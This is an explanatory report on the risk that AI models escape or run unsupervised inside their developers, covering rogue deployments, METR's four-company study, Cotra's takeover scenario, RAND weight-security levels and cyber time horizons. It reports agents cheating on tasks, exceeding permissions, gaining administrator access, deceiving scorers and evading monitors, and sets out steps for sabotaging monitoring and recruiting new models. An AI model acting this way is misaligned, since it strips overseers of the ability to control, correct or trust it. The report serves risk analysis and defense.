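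Anthropic, which has introduced many of the defenses described here, judged in April 2026 that any single attempt by Mythos Preview to get weights out was "somewhat unlikely to succeed". It expected its monitoring to catch failed attempts before the model could make many more. But it considered weight security and monitoring only a weak reason to think the risk was low. It put more trust in the model's apparent lack of any inclination to leave, and in its limited ability to do major harm if it did. Four months later, according to Axios, the company raised its overall estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents.

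Saxe doesn't expect today's methods to last either, warning that what is true now about keeping models safe "won't be true in a year". Training runs will use more copies of a model, working for longer on more realistic tasks, and realistic tasks require more access to the outside world. The OpenAI models had a way to download software, for instance, because engineers need one in real work.

His warning applies most strongly to sandboxes and other software barriers, which a model is more likely to beat if it is better at hacking. A slow cable works just as well against a model with a time horizon of a month as against one with a time horizon of a day. The pressure to replace it is more likely to come from the company, which will want a faster cable as its business grows.

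## The case that the greater danger is a model running unsupervised inside the company

An escaped model would have to find hardware to run on, whereas inside the datacenter its weights are already on suitable machines. Some researchers therefore worry less about a model escaping than about it using its developer's computers without anyone monitoring what it does.

In Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024), Buck Shlegeris introduced the term "rogue deployment" for any running copy of a model to which the developer's safety measures don't apply. The deployment is external if the copy runs on outside hardware, and internal if it runs in the developer's datacenter. People can start one too. An employee might skip the safety steps out of laziness, or a hacker who can't get the weights out might use the model where it is.

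Shlegeris argues that an AI that was not wildly more capable than people would have to take many suspicious actions to cause a catastrophe, and monitors could notice any of them. Starting a rogue deployment might take only a few, after which the model could do the rest unobserved. If monitors noticed 1% of suspicious actions, a plan that needed five hundred of them would have a less than 1% chance of going unnoticed, while a plan that needed five would have a 95% chance. Shlegeris suggests that even ten processors for an hour might allow thousands of unmonitored steps, which the model could use to look for a longer-lasting rogue deployment.

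### A file that never moves

Most of the barriers around the weights are meant to stop someone from reading or copying a file, and an internal rogue deployment may not need to do either. An agent can send requests to the inference server, as every legitimate agent in the company does, and the server runs the model for it. Nothing large leaves the building, so an outflow limit has no effect. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an explainer from a nonprofit that gives career advice, notes that OpenAI, like Anthropic, requires two people to approve access to the weights. That rule would hinder a model trying to take the file, but not one that only wanted to run more copies of itself inside the company.

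Anthropic's ratings give this position some support. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* listed eight ways its model Claude Opus 4.6 might contribute to a catastrophe, and treated self-exfiltration and a persistent internal rogue deployment as separate cases. Anthropic rated monitoring as a moderate safeguard against self-exfiltration, and added that detection was likely and the stakes were limited. It rated monitoring as only a weak safeguard against the internal deployment, where the one stronger protection it listed was the model's apparent lack of inclination.

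Anthropic also expected internal use to account for a substantial share of the total risk from sabotage, because its models get their most powerful tools and permissions there first and have large amounts of computing power within reach. But it thought a persistent rogue deployment inside the company would require more frequent misbehavior than an escape. Shlegeris may be right that such a deployment is easy to start, but it is harder to keep going.

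### What METR found at four companies

The most thorough public evidence is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR then asked whether agents inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

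METR concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. They could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents that could easily check their progress completed software projects that take human experts days or weeks, but they did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. In one test, METR gave Anthropic's best internal models 32 strategies for getting around the company's monitoring, half of them effective and half not. 80,000 Hours reports that the models did little better than chance at telling which were which. These results bear on the claim that a model able to do multi-day cyber work would get past any protection, because these agents could already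 do some engineering work of that length but were still poor at staying hidden.

METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely cheated or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. But a rogue deployment could begin as a way to finish ordinary work, because tasks usually come with a limited computing budget and more computing power makes success more likely. 80,000 Hours describes an agent that got around a similar limit. It was told to use a particular AI model through an account that had no credit left. The agent noted that the scorer would check only the results, then searched online for a free model and used that.

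Wide permissions and uneven monitoring gave agents the opportunity to run unsupervised. Agents often had the same access as the employees they worked for. The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behavior, but varied in quality. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned Claude, and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. But he had an advantage over a real model because he could plan in private. The most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and METR thought that monitors able to read Rein's notes would have caught him almost immediately.

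Rein expected a misaligned model to be discovered within days, or weeks at most, because it would have to act many times to achieve anything. Anthropic has been fixing the weaknesses he found. It was the first company to let an outsider test its monitoring from within, so his results are no reason to think the other three companies were safer.

METR depended on the companies' cooperation. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and each could redact information about itself. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its assessment. It stands by its conclusions, and these concessions seem more likely to have made its account milder than harsher.

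A bigger limitation is that the findings describe February and March 2026, and METR expected agents to become able to sustain much more robust deployments within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a newer assessment by METR staff, but it is no substitute because it is based solely on Anthropic's own account.

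### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, who led the four-company study with Hjalmar Wijk, was more worried by the end of the summer. In August 2026, after helping METR investigate the Hugging Face incident, she forecast that frontier agents would probably be able to carry out a covert, persistent rogue deployment within six months, by about the end of February 2027. In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview on 1 September, she said the forecast assumed no "dramatic improvement in the security posture" of the companies. She thought agents might already have the ability, but said she had neither the expertise nor enough knowledge of the companies' security to be sure.

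In the spring, one of the main reassurances was that the agents were poor at stealth. The agents in the July incident also made little effort to hide from people, but Cotra doubts this was a fixed limitation. They had worked hard to deceive an automatic scorer they expected to check their work, and she thinks they might have done the same to human reviewers if they had expected any. That is plausible, but outsiders can't test it because OpenAI has withdrawn the main model involved.

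Cotra describes how a rogue deployment could grow from there:

1. Agents gain a foothold of perhaps 100 to 10,000 copies, using a share of the company's computing power too small to attract notice.
2. They interfere with the systems that are supposed to detect and remove them.
3. The company keeps training new models, and the rogue agents recruit these, either by giving them instructions or by tampering with their training data.
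4. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the rogue agents effectively control it and the development of future models.
5. By then, governments and armed forces depend on those models, so the agents may be able to seize power by force.

Cotra's six-month forecast is for the foothold, as she explained on 30 August after readers asked questions. She thinks it plausible that the later steps would follow, but gives no date for them. The forecast was easy to misread as a date for the last step, partly because she had also written that the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover.

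The foothold has the most evidence behind it. A few hundred extra agents would be hard to spot in a company that, according to Cotra, had launched tens of thousands on a single test. Keeping the foothold would be much harder. Cotra imagines investigators finding a deployment that began six months earlier. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a daily risk of discovery below 0.4%. An even chance of lasting one week, which is closer to what Rein expected in the spring, allows a daily risk of about 9%, more than twenty times as high.

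Cotra thinks the agents might manage this by interfering with the monitoring, though they would have to keep running long enough to do it. They could also stay hidden because AI agents make so many odd mistakes that an employee who noticed a sign of sabotage might take it for another one. Companies also rely on other AI agents to read the records, and a rogue deployment could try to mislead those agents.

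The later steps are based on reasoning rather than observation. Cotra accepts that each one also gives people more time to notice that something is wrong. She expects slower AI progress to help them, but doesn't think it would guarantee that they found the deployment.

### The off switch and the budget

The most obvious reply is that the company owns the machines. Its staff know where the datacenter is and can cut the power, but they may never find a copy on a stranger's server. Shlegeris agrees that a company can shut down internal deployments more reliably than escaped copies, though doing so is expensive. But he thinks internal deployments may be much harder to prevent than exfiltration.

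OpenAI saw a small example of this danger on 19 July, when some of its agents gained administrator access to the cluster they were running on. Cotra told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the agents were so "loud" that they alerted the company's security staff, and that their run ended very quickly.

Quieter agents would be harder to stop, because the company would have to know about them before it had a reason to switch its machines off. A company that only suspected a rogue deployment would be reluctant to stop serving its customers while it investigated. Switching the machines off also wouldn't undo any changes the agents had already made to code or training data. Rein expected staff to find and reverse most of these changes after a deployment of a few days, but the search would be much larger after six months.

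Tighter control of credentials and computing budgets would make a rogue deployment harder to start. An agent that has its own login, a fixed budget and no permission to launch other agents can't start much of one. Limits like these seem to have mattered in July. Cotra thinks the agents would probably have started a rogue deployment if one of them had found an easy way, but that they lacked the permissions in the period she studied. The administrator access that other agents gained on 19 July might have been enough.

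The company could also send every request for the model's output through one interface that records and checks it, so that monitoring covers every agent, no matter who launched it. An agent with direct access to the weights could run the model outside this interface, which is a good reason to deny research agents that access. Shlegeris thought internal deployments would probably be a serious problem if AI did much of a company's research with direct access. He was unsure how much it would cost to monitor all internal use carefully enough.

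Computing power is expensive, so companies already track its use. A thousand unexplained agents should show up in the billing records. But software keeps those records, and a model with enough access could alter them, whereas it could not change the speed of a physical cable. The model might also use computing time that somebody had approved for another purpose. A computing budget is therefore a more reliable way to limit the size of a rogue deployment than to detect one.

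These controls also slow down work, which matters to a company racing its competitors. Employees give agents broad permissions so that the agents don't have to keep stopping to ask. Cotra would also try to weaken the model's motive, above all by removing the training tasks that reward cheating. She considers all of this a minimum and doubts it would be enough.

### Agreement with the other two positions

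Much of this should be familiar to people who expect a skilled model to get its weights out. Dean's forecast includes partial subversion, which is close to an internal rogue deployment, and he expects it well before self-exfiltration. Moving his table forward by five months to match the pace of progress in 2026 would put its 30% chance of partial subversion at about the end of Cotra's six months. Her "probably" is more pessimistic, but both expect the internal danger to come first.

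They disagree with Leike's emphasis on models escaping. If Cotra is right, a model could do its worst damage without ever copying its weights elsewhere, so the burden of proof that Leike put on developers should also cover unmonitored use inside the company. The loss of control would be less final at first, because the developer could still shut the model down.

Someone can consistently believe that a slow network connection would keep the weights in the datacenter and that the model might still take over the company. Shlegeris suspected that internal deployments were the bigger problem mostly because he was optimistic about simple ways to prevent exfiltration. Greenblatt, who proposed outflow limits, later investigated the July incident with Cotra.

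But the defenses around the weights depend more on what happens inside the company than they appear to. A rogue deployment that had weakened the monitoring could try to weaken the software limits next, or write code that later ran on the inference server. A physical limit would be harder to weaken this way. Even with a physical limit in place, as Cotra points out, agents that couldn't take their own weights out might set up publicly available models on outside computers and instruct them to help.

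## How strong the security around model weights is

Outsiders can't easily tell which companies have installed protections such as a slow cable or a locked-down inference server, because companies rarely describe their security in detail, which would help attackers. Outsiders usually judge security on a scale from RAND, the research organisation whose grades of attacker Dean used in his forecast. RAND (2024) set out the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, after interviewing 32 experts, mostly from government, the security industry and the AI companies. It grades attackers from OC1 to OC5 (for operational capacity) and defenses from SL1 to SL5 (for security level). A company at SL3 should be able to stop an OC3 attacker, but not an OC4 one.

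### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades a hacking operation by the size and skill of its team, the time and money it spends, and what it has in place beforehand. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study on protecting research ideas, keeps the same definitions.

| Attacker | Who this includes | Team | Time | Budget (up to) | Matching defense |
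|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and better hackers who attack at random | 1 person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professionals, and capable groups on low-priority jobs | 1 person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | SL3 |
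| OC4 | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The budgets cover a single operation and exclude whatever the attacker built earlier. This matters most for states, which stockpile and reuse zero-days, so another operation costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer.

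RAND put insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal group. The figures for OC3 don't describe insiders, though. A disgruntled senior researcher has no team and little money but can already reach sensitive systems.

Security designed for a given class of attacker does not stop every attack from that class. RAND defined SL4 as security that can likely thwart most ordinary operations by leading states, and it estimated that the top states can run more than a hundred such operations a year. A company that stopped 98% of them would still have about an even chance of losing its weights after 35 attempts. RAND described SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

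### What separates SL3, SL4 and SL5

SL1 and SL2 mainly require a company to apply ordinary good practice thoroughly. The company keeps the weights on servers instead of laptops, encrypts them, and updates its software promptly. The experts largely agreed on these measures. SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, who RAND thought were one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

At SL3, the company assumes the attacker already has some access or knows of a flaw that nobody else has found. It stores the weights centrally and gives fewer people access to them. Those people can use the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult. The most sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. An elite outside team that has seen the designs and code tries to break in, sometimes by acting as an insider. The company also needs two independent layers of security, so that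 one failure does not expose the weights.

At SL4, the company builds the most critical protections into hardware instead of relying on ordinary software. Hardware caps how fast data can leave the weight storage, which is the strictest form of outflow limit. Special-purpose devices handle every outside connection, and the processors keep the weights encrypted even while the model runs. SL4 also requires four independent layers of security and a security team that has dealt with intelligence agencies and regularly tries to take the weights itself.

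At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world, and the rules prevent even approved staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. Nobody works near the weights unsupervised. Engineers prove mathematically that key hardware behaves as designed, and the company makes its own equipment and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. Eight independent layers of security protect the weights. RAND exempted models in production from complete isolation because they have to answer customers, but said companies would need more research to run such models at SL5. In 2024, it considered SL5 "currently not possible" for anyone and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

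The experts disagreed much more about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, and others called such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. They also disagreed about outflow limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The measures listed for SL4 and SL5 are therefore a reasonable summary of informed opinion, but a company that adopted all of them could not be sure of stopping a state.

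### Where the companies stand

The best-known estimates are out of date. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that most AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. Both speakers knew the field well, but these were personal estimates made before models as capable as Mythos Preview existed.

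More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the report, Anthropic's weight protections are designed to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several new zero-days. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop such attackers.

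If that is right, no frontier developer has reached SL4. Anthropic knows far less about its competitors' security than its own, but its admission about itself is credible because it is unflattering. Anthropic's stated aim also falls a little short of full SL3, because it doesn't cover attacks by sophisticated insiders. RAND's example of an OC3 insider is a senior member of the research team, and Anthropic counts as sophisticated anyone who can get access to the systems that process the weights.

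Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights, including two-person approval for access, physical security keys for logging in, and a fresh login every hour for the most powerful cloud accounts. The ten also include strict lists of permitted programs and limits on outgoing data, which are higher on RAND's scale, at SL4, although RAND would want hardware to enforce the data limits. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying the six, so readers of the public version can't tell which controls have known gaps.

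Anthropic's security has probably improved during 2026. In early April, the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defenses, so it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had done so by early summer. The work reduced the number of employees and automated programs with standing access to systems containing weights. The company listed both theft and its own models "hacking out of Anthropic systems" among the risks it had to prepare for.

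Defenses may fall behind attackers even as they improve. Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it rents computing power from more providers, some of which have less mature security. It also expects models' hacking skills to improve faster than defenses, and thieves to become more interested in the weights as Anthropic closes off easier ways to copy its models' capabilities.

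Suppliers are another weakness. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling firms obtained a key that gave them access to Anthropic's models, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and said nobody had reached the weights. At SL3, RAND expects a company's suppliers to be about as secure as the company itself, and this incident suggests some of Anthropic's were not.

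The most useful information for judging the risk of self-exfiltration would be which systems an agent could reach from where it works. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, said the company had not fully answered some questions, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish a full answer, since attackers could use it to find their way through those systems. But the company could give one in confidence to a regulator or an outside evaluator.

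### OpenAI's research network after July 2026

OpenAI has published more about the security of its sandboxes than about the security of its weights. The models that attacked Hugging Face had no direct internet connection, but they could reach shared services inside OpenAI that gave them an indirect route to the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI described a new design for its research network. The design is meant to keep damage from spreading if an attacker takes over any single program, service or machine, perhaps through a previously unknown flaw.

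OpenAI now requires model-written code that it considers risky or untrusted to run in a virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, which separates the code from the physical computer. Two layers of network controls restrict what the code can contact, one around the sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines. OpenAI is limiting outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk work gets no direct or indirect internet access, except through a controlled service that supplies stored copies of web content when a task needs them.

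The second network layer adds protection only to the extent that it is independent of the first. If one stolen administrator password opened both, the second layer would add no protection against an agent that had it. This was a realistic worry, because some of OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to their own cluster on 19 July. OpenAI says it has added controls to stop a program from changing the limits on its own network access, and firewalls that work independently of the other barriers.

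OpenAI was still putting parts of this design in place when it published the report. It was also building tools that use its own models to test the network regularly, hoping to find weaknesses before an agent does.

These changes should make it harder to get from a sandbox to any other system, including one that holds weights. Alarms for unusually large transfers could also help, because weight files are so big. But the network and isolation measures don't change who may read the weights, and OpenAI already required two people to approve that access. The new design would therefore do more to stop an agent confined to a sandbox than one that already had access to the weights for its work.

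### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

Anthropic has its own grades, called AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, is defined differently from RAND's SL3 despite the similar name. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced that Claude Opus 4 would be the first model released under ASL-3. Anthropic had promised in its policy that a model at this level would be highly protected against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams.

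In November 2025, Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company had probably broken this promise, made in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic serves its models from many datacenters owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so those datacenters must hold copies of the weights. If a senior executive at one of those companies ordered staff to steal the weights, they would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic had published a paper on what it would take to protect a model from someone with that kind of access, and he took this as a sign that ordinary datacenters didn't yet meet the requirements.

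Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that ASL-3 protections applied to every cloud where the company's models ran. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy. In May 2025, Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats ASL-3 was meant to stop, and Karnofsky read this exclusion as covering people at a cloud provider who had access to the machines. He also doubted that any of the cloud companies had a team for stealing from its partners, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was at its current level.

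Habryka objected that hardly anyone would call an Amazon executive an Anthropic insider. He thought Karnofsky's reading would exclude two or three thousand people from the promise, while most readers would have expected it to exclude fifty to a hundred. Karnofsky replied that he didn't believe thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy's definition concerned access to the machines, which is much easier for a datacenter owner to get than access to the weights.

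Habryka seems to have the better argument about the wording. A promise to withstand corporate espionage would lead most readers to expect protection from a rival company's staff, wherever the servers are. Karnofsky more or less conceded that the text could be clearer and said he would push for a revision. Their views on the practical risk were closer than they sounded. Habryka gave about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year, and he didn't think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless.

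People also disagree about how easily a provider's staff could take the weights. Amazon says it designed its cloud servers so that no employee, however senior, can read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections.

The dispute matters less for self-exfiltration than for theft, because an AI agent working inside Anthropic has no physical access to a server in an Amazon datacenter. But Habryka's broader point, that the weights are only as secure as the least secure place that holds a copy, applies to both. A company that serves a model from dozens of sites therefore needs good isolation and limits on outgoing data at all of them.

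### The effort to reach SL5

Thiergart and Phil Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, co-lead the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. In May 2025, Thiergart said the task force aimed to give American AI companies the option of adopting SL5 within three years, or by about May 2028. She thought the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two years.

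Thiergart thinks a company can reach SL4 by itself, but SL5 will require AI companies, cloud providers and the government to work together. The government already knows how to protect secrets at this level, but some of its methods would be hard to use at an AI company. Security clearances take too long, and many of the technical staff are not American citizens. Strict limits on who can see which information would slow research. Few engineers want to move to a remote datacenter. Her main suggestion was to make the systems radically simpler, so that attackers would have fewer places to look for flaws.

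About half of the three years has now passed. It is hard to tell from outside how far the task force has got, but Anthropic's statement in August 2026 implies that no company had reached even SL4. Thiergart asked whether a company could keep a model running for users at SL5 at all, a question RAND had left open in 2024. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a purpose-built datacenter that would make this possible. It would divide the system into strictly separated parts, some of them joined by devices that physically let data flow in only one direction. The datacenter would have limited connectivity, and its operator could not readily change the software. That might suit a government agency or a company's internal research, but it would be a poor fit for a public chatbot that its developer updates every few weeks.

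The companies have made few firm promises to go this far. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that Anthropic's newer policy includes SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic also set a goal of starting "moonshot" security research projects. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company said its goals were not hard commitments. This is understandable, because if only one company paid for SL5, it would fall behind its competitors. Ladish guessed in 2024 that SL5 might cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

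Even SL5 might not hold forever. Thiergart doesn't think anyone can indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than people. She wants strong containment because it would give people time to find something better.

### A model on a scale built for people

A model working inside the company looks most like the insider in OC3. It has little money and no team of spies, but it has a login, a job to do and some knowledge of the company's systems. Thiergart also wants companies to treat capable models as a new kind of insider. Several SL3 measures, such as copy-resistant interfaces and two-person approval, work against a model much as they do against a person.

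In other ways, a model doesn't fit any of the five grades. RAND assumed that each grade of attacker can do everything the lower grades can, but a model's abilities are much more uneven. RAND expected only states to have large supplies of zero-days, yet Mythos Preview found thousands. An OC4 team could climb a fence or carry a disk out of a building, but the model can't do either without a person's help.

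A company's RAND grade can therefore be misleading about self-exfiltration. Guards, searches for hidden devices and background checks on investors all count toward the higher grades, but they do little to stop a model from copying itself out. A company without them might be an easy target for foreign spies but still be able to stop its own models from taking the weights, provided that its network was well isolated and the cables out of it were slow. A company with excellent guards and carefully vetted staff might still be vulnerable to its own models if it let its AI agents use the same accounts as senior engineers.

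Two-person approval protects against human insiders because a dishonest employee will usually be paired with an honest one. Two copies of a model have the same weights and would probably behave alike, so if one copy requested access that would let it escape, another might well approve the request. To get the same protection, the company would need a person or a different model to give the second approval.

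RAND has begun to account for AI used inside companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase might reveal restricted research to an employee not cleared to see it. Such a leak would be accidental, but it is still a reason to give an agent no more access than the person using it has.

RAND's 2024 study covered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. An internal rogue deployment can use the weights where they already are, so a company could in principle reach SL5 and still have one. Some of the measures would still help prevent one. At SL3, for example, a company should avoid any use of the model that bypasses its monitoring, which would block many of the ways to start an unsupervised copy.

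## How long a cyber task would be long enough

RAND measures an attacker in people, months and money, while researchers usually measure a model's hacking skill by its time horizon. Estimating how close models are to matching a criminal group or a state requires converting one measure into the other, and reasonable ways of doing so give answers that are years apart.

### Measuring a time horizon

METR developed the method for software work, and others have since applied it to hacking. Researchers collect tasks of many lengths, such as finding a weakness in a program and using it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They time human experts on some of the tasks and ask experts to estimate the rest. Then they run a model on every task and record how often it succeeds. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so the researchers fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length.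 A common choice is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, whatever the value of b.

Suppose h is two hours and b is 1. The model would then complete 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Researchers can also calculate the task length for a stricter success rate, and this model's 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

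All these lengths are the time a human would need to do the task. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents, points out that a horizon is therefore not how long an agent can work unattended.

Horizons have tended to grow by doubling, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple mechanism that would produce this. If a task takes n independent steps and the model fails each one with probability ε, it completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, from about 69 steps at a 1% error rate to about 138 at 0.5%.

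### The trend since 2025

In an early study of hacking tasks, published in June 2025, the researcher Sean Peters found that the best models had a time horizon of six minutes, which was doubling about every five months. Peters acknowledged the study's weaknesses: each model got one attempt at each task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions.

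This work led to the founding of Lyptus Research, a nonprofit, as Peters recounts in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. Lyptus measured again in 2026, with help from ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the best models Lyptus tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had a horizon of about three hours. Lyptus found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

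Peters's earlier trend would have predicted only about 18 minutes by February 2026, when Opus 4.6 came out. Models improved quickly in those months, but some of the tenfold difference probably comes from the new tasks and timings, so a single trend line shouldn't combine results from different studies.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses its own set of tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software work imply a similar 4.2 months. AISI reports horizons at an 80% success rate, so its horizons look shorter than Lyptus's. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

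Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above both of AISI's trends. AISI also ran out of tasks hard enough to challenge them. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted a limit on how much text the model could process.

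Researchers estimate a model's horizon by finding the task length at which its success rate falls off. If the model doesn't fail any tasks, they can say that its horizon is longer than those tasks but not how much longer. METR's measurements of software work have a similar ceiling, and METR excludes models with horizons above 16 hours when it fits trends. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so any horizon in hours published for the first half of 2026 is best read as a minimum for the models available in December.

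The limit on tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, also makes a large difference. Both AISI and Lyptus capped them at 2 to 2.5 million per task. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus let it retry its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. The higher limit alone produced a gain equal to ten months of progress at a 5.7-month doubling time. An agent inside an AI company could easily have even more tokens, so the published horizons probably understate what it could do on tasks of this kind.

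### Four different thresholds

The claim that a model would get out once it can do cyber work "that takes human experts several days" most naturally refers to one expert's time, which would be between 16 and 40 working hours. Given the results on 12-hour tasks, the best models may already be able to do tasks of that length.

One expert working for several days is weaker than RAND's OC2 attacker, though, and a company at SL2 should be able to stop an OC2 attacker. A model has the advantages of working faster and already being inside, so RAND's levels alone can't show whether it would be stopped. But the ability to do tasks that take an expert several days is much weaker evidence that a model could escape than it sounds.

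The forecast that accompanies *AI 2027* uses a more demanding unit. Dean defines a model's "hacking horizon" as the length of hacking task, measured by the time a team of five top professionals would need, at which the model can solve half of the tasks. The model must also match or beat the team on either cost or time. He projected that the leading company's best model would have a hacking horizon of 50 minutes in December 2025 and five hours in December 2026.

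A horizon measured on one expert can't be compared directly with these numbers. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon is 10.5 hours. Five people would finish a task of that length in 2.1 hours if they could divide it perfectly, but would need the full 10.5 if they couldn't divide it at all. On Dean's scale, the same result could be well below his figure for December 2026 or about twice that figure. This doesn't account for his experts being better than those Lyptus timed.

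The 300-day tasks in Dean's poll of security professionals correspond to a hacking horizon of roughly 3,000 hours, which is 9.2 doublings from five hours. If the horizon doubles every five months, models would reach 3,000 hours around October 2030, and if it doubles every eight months, in early 2033. Dean projects October 2027, which requires the horizon to double about once a month. His date is earlier mostly because he assumes that hacking skill grows along with the speed of AI research. That assumption can't be tested against the published trends, which cover only the past.

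A third threshold is the "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", a system that could plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks over weeks or months without continuous human oversight, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or possibly an intelligence agency. The weeks or months refer to how long the operation lasts, not how long the work would take a human. A fast model might do months of human work in a few days, or might spend months waiting for the right moment while doing very little.

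Such an agent would also have to obtain money and computing power, keep its servers running and avoid shutdown. A model copying itself out of a datacenter needs most of these skills only after it has left. A company that waited for signs of all of them would wait too long, since a model could get its weights out even if it then failed to keep them running. Conversely, a model that could survive on poorly secured computers might still be unable to break out of a well-guarded datacenter.

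AI companies' safety frameworks describe what a model can do rather than how long the work takes. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches "Critical", the level above "High", if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

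By this standard, AI has already passed the threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, was at the Critical level. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that this was the company's first model to reach that level. AISI has since said that its own tests support the rating for both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

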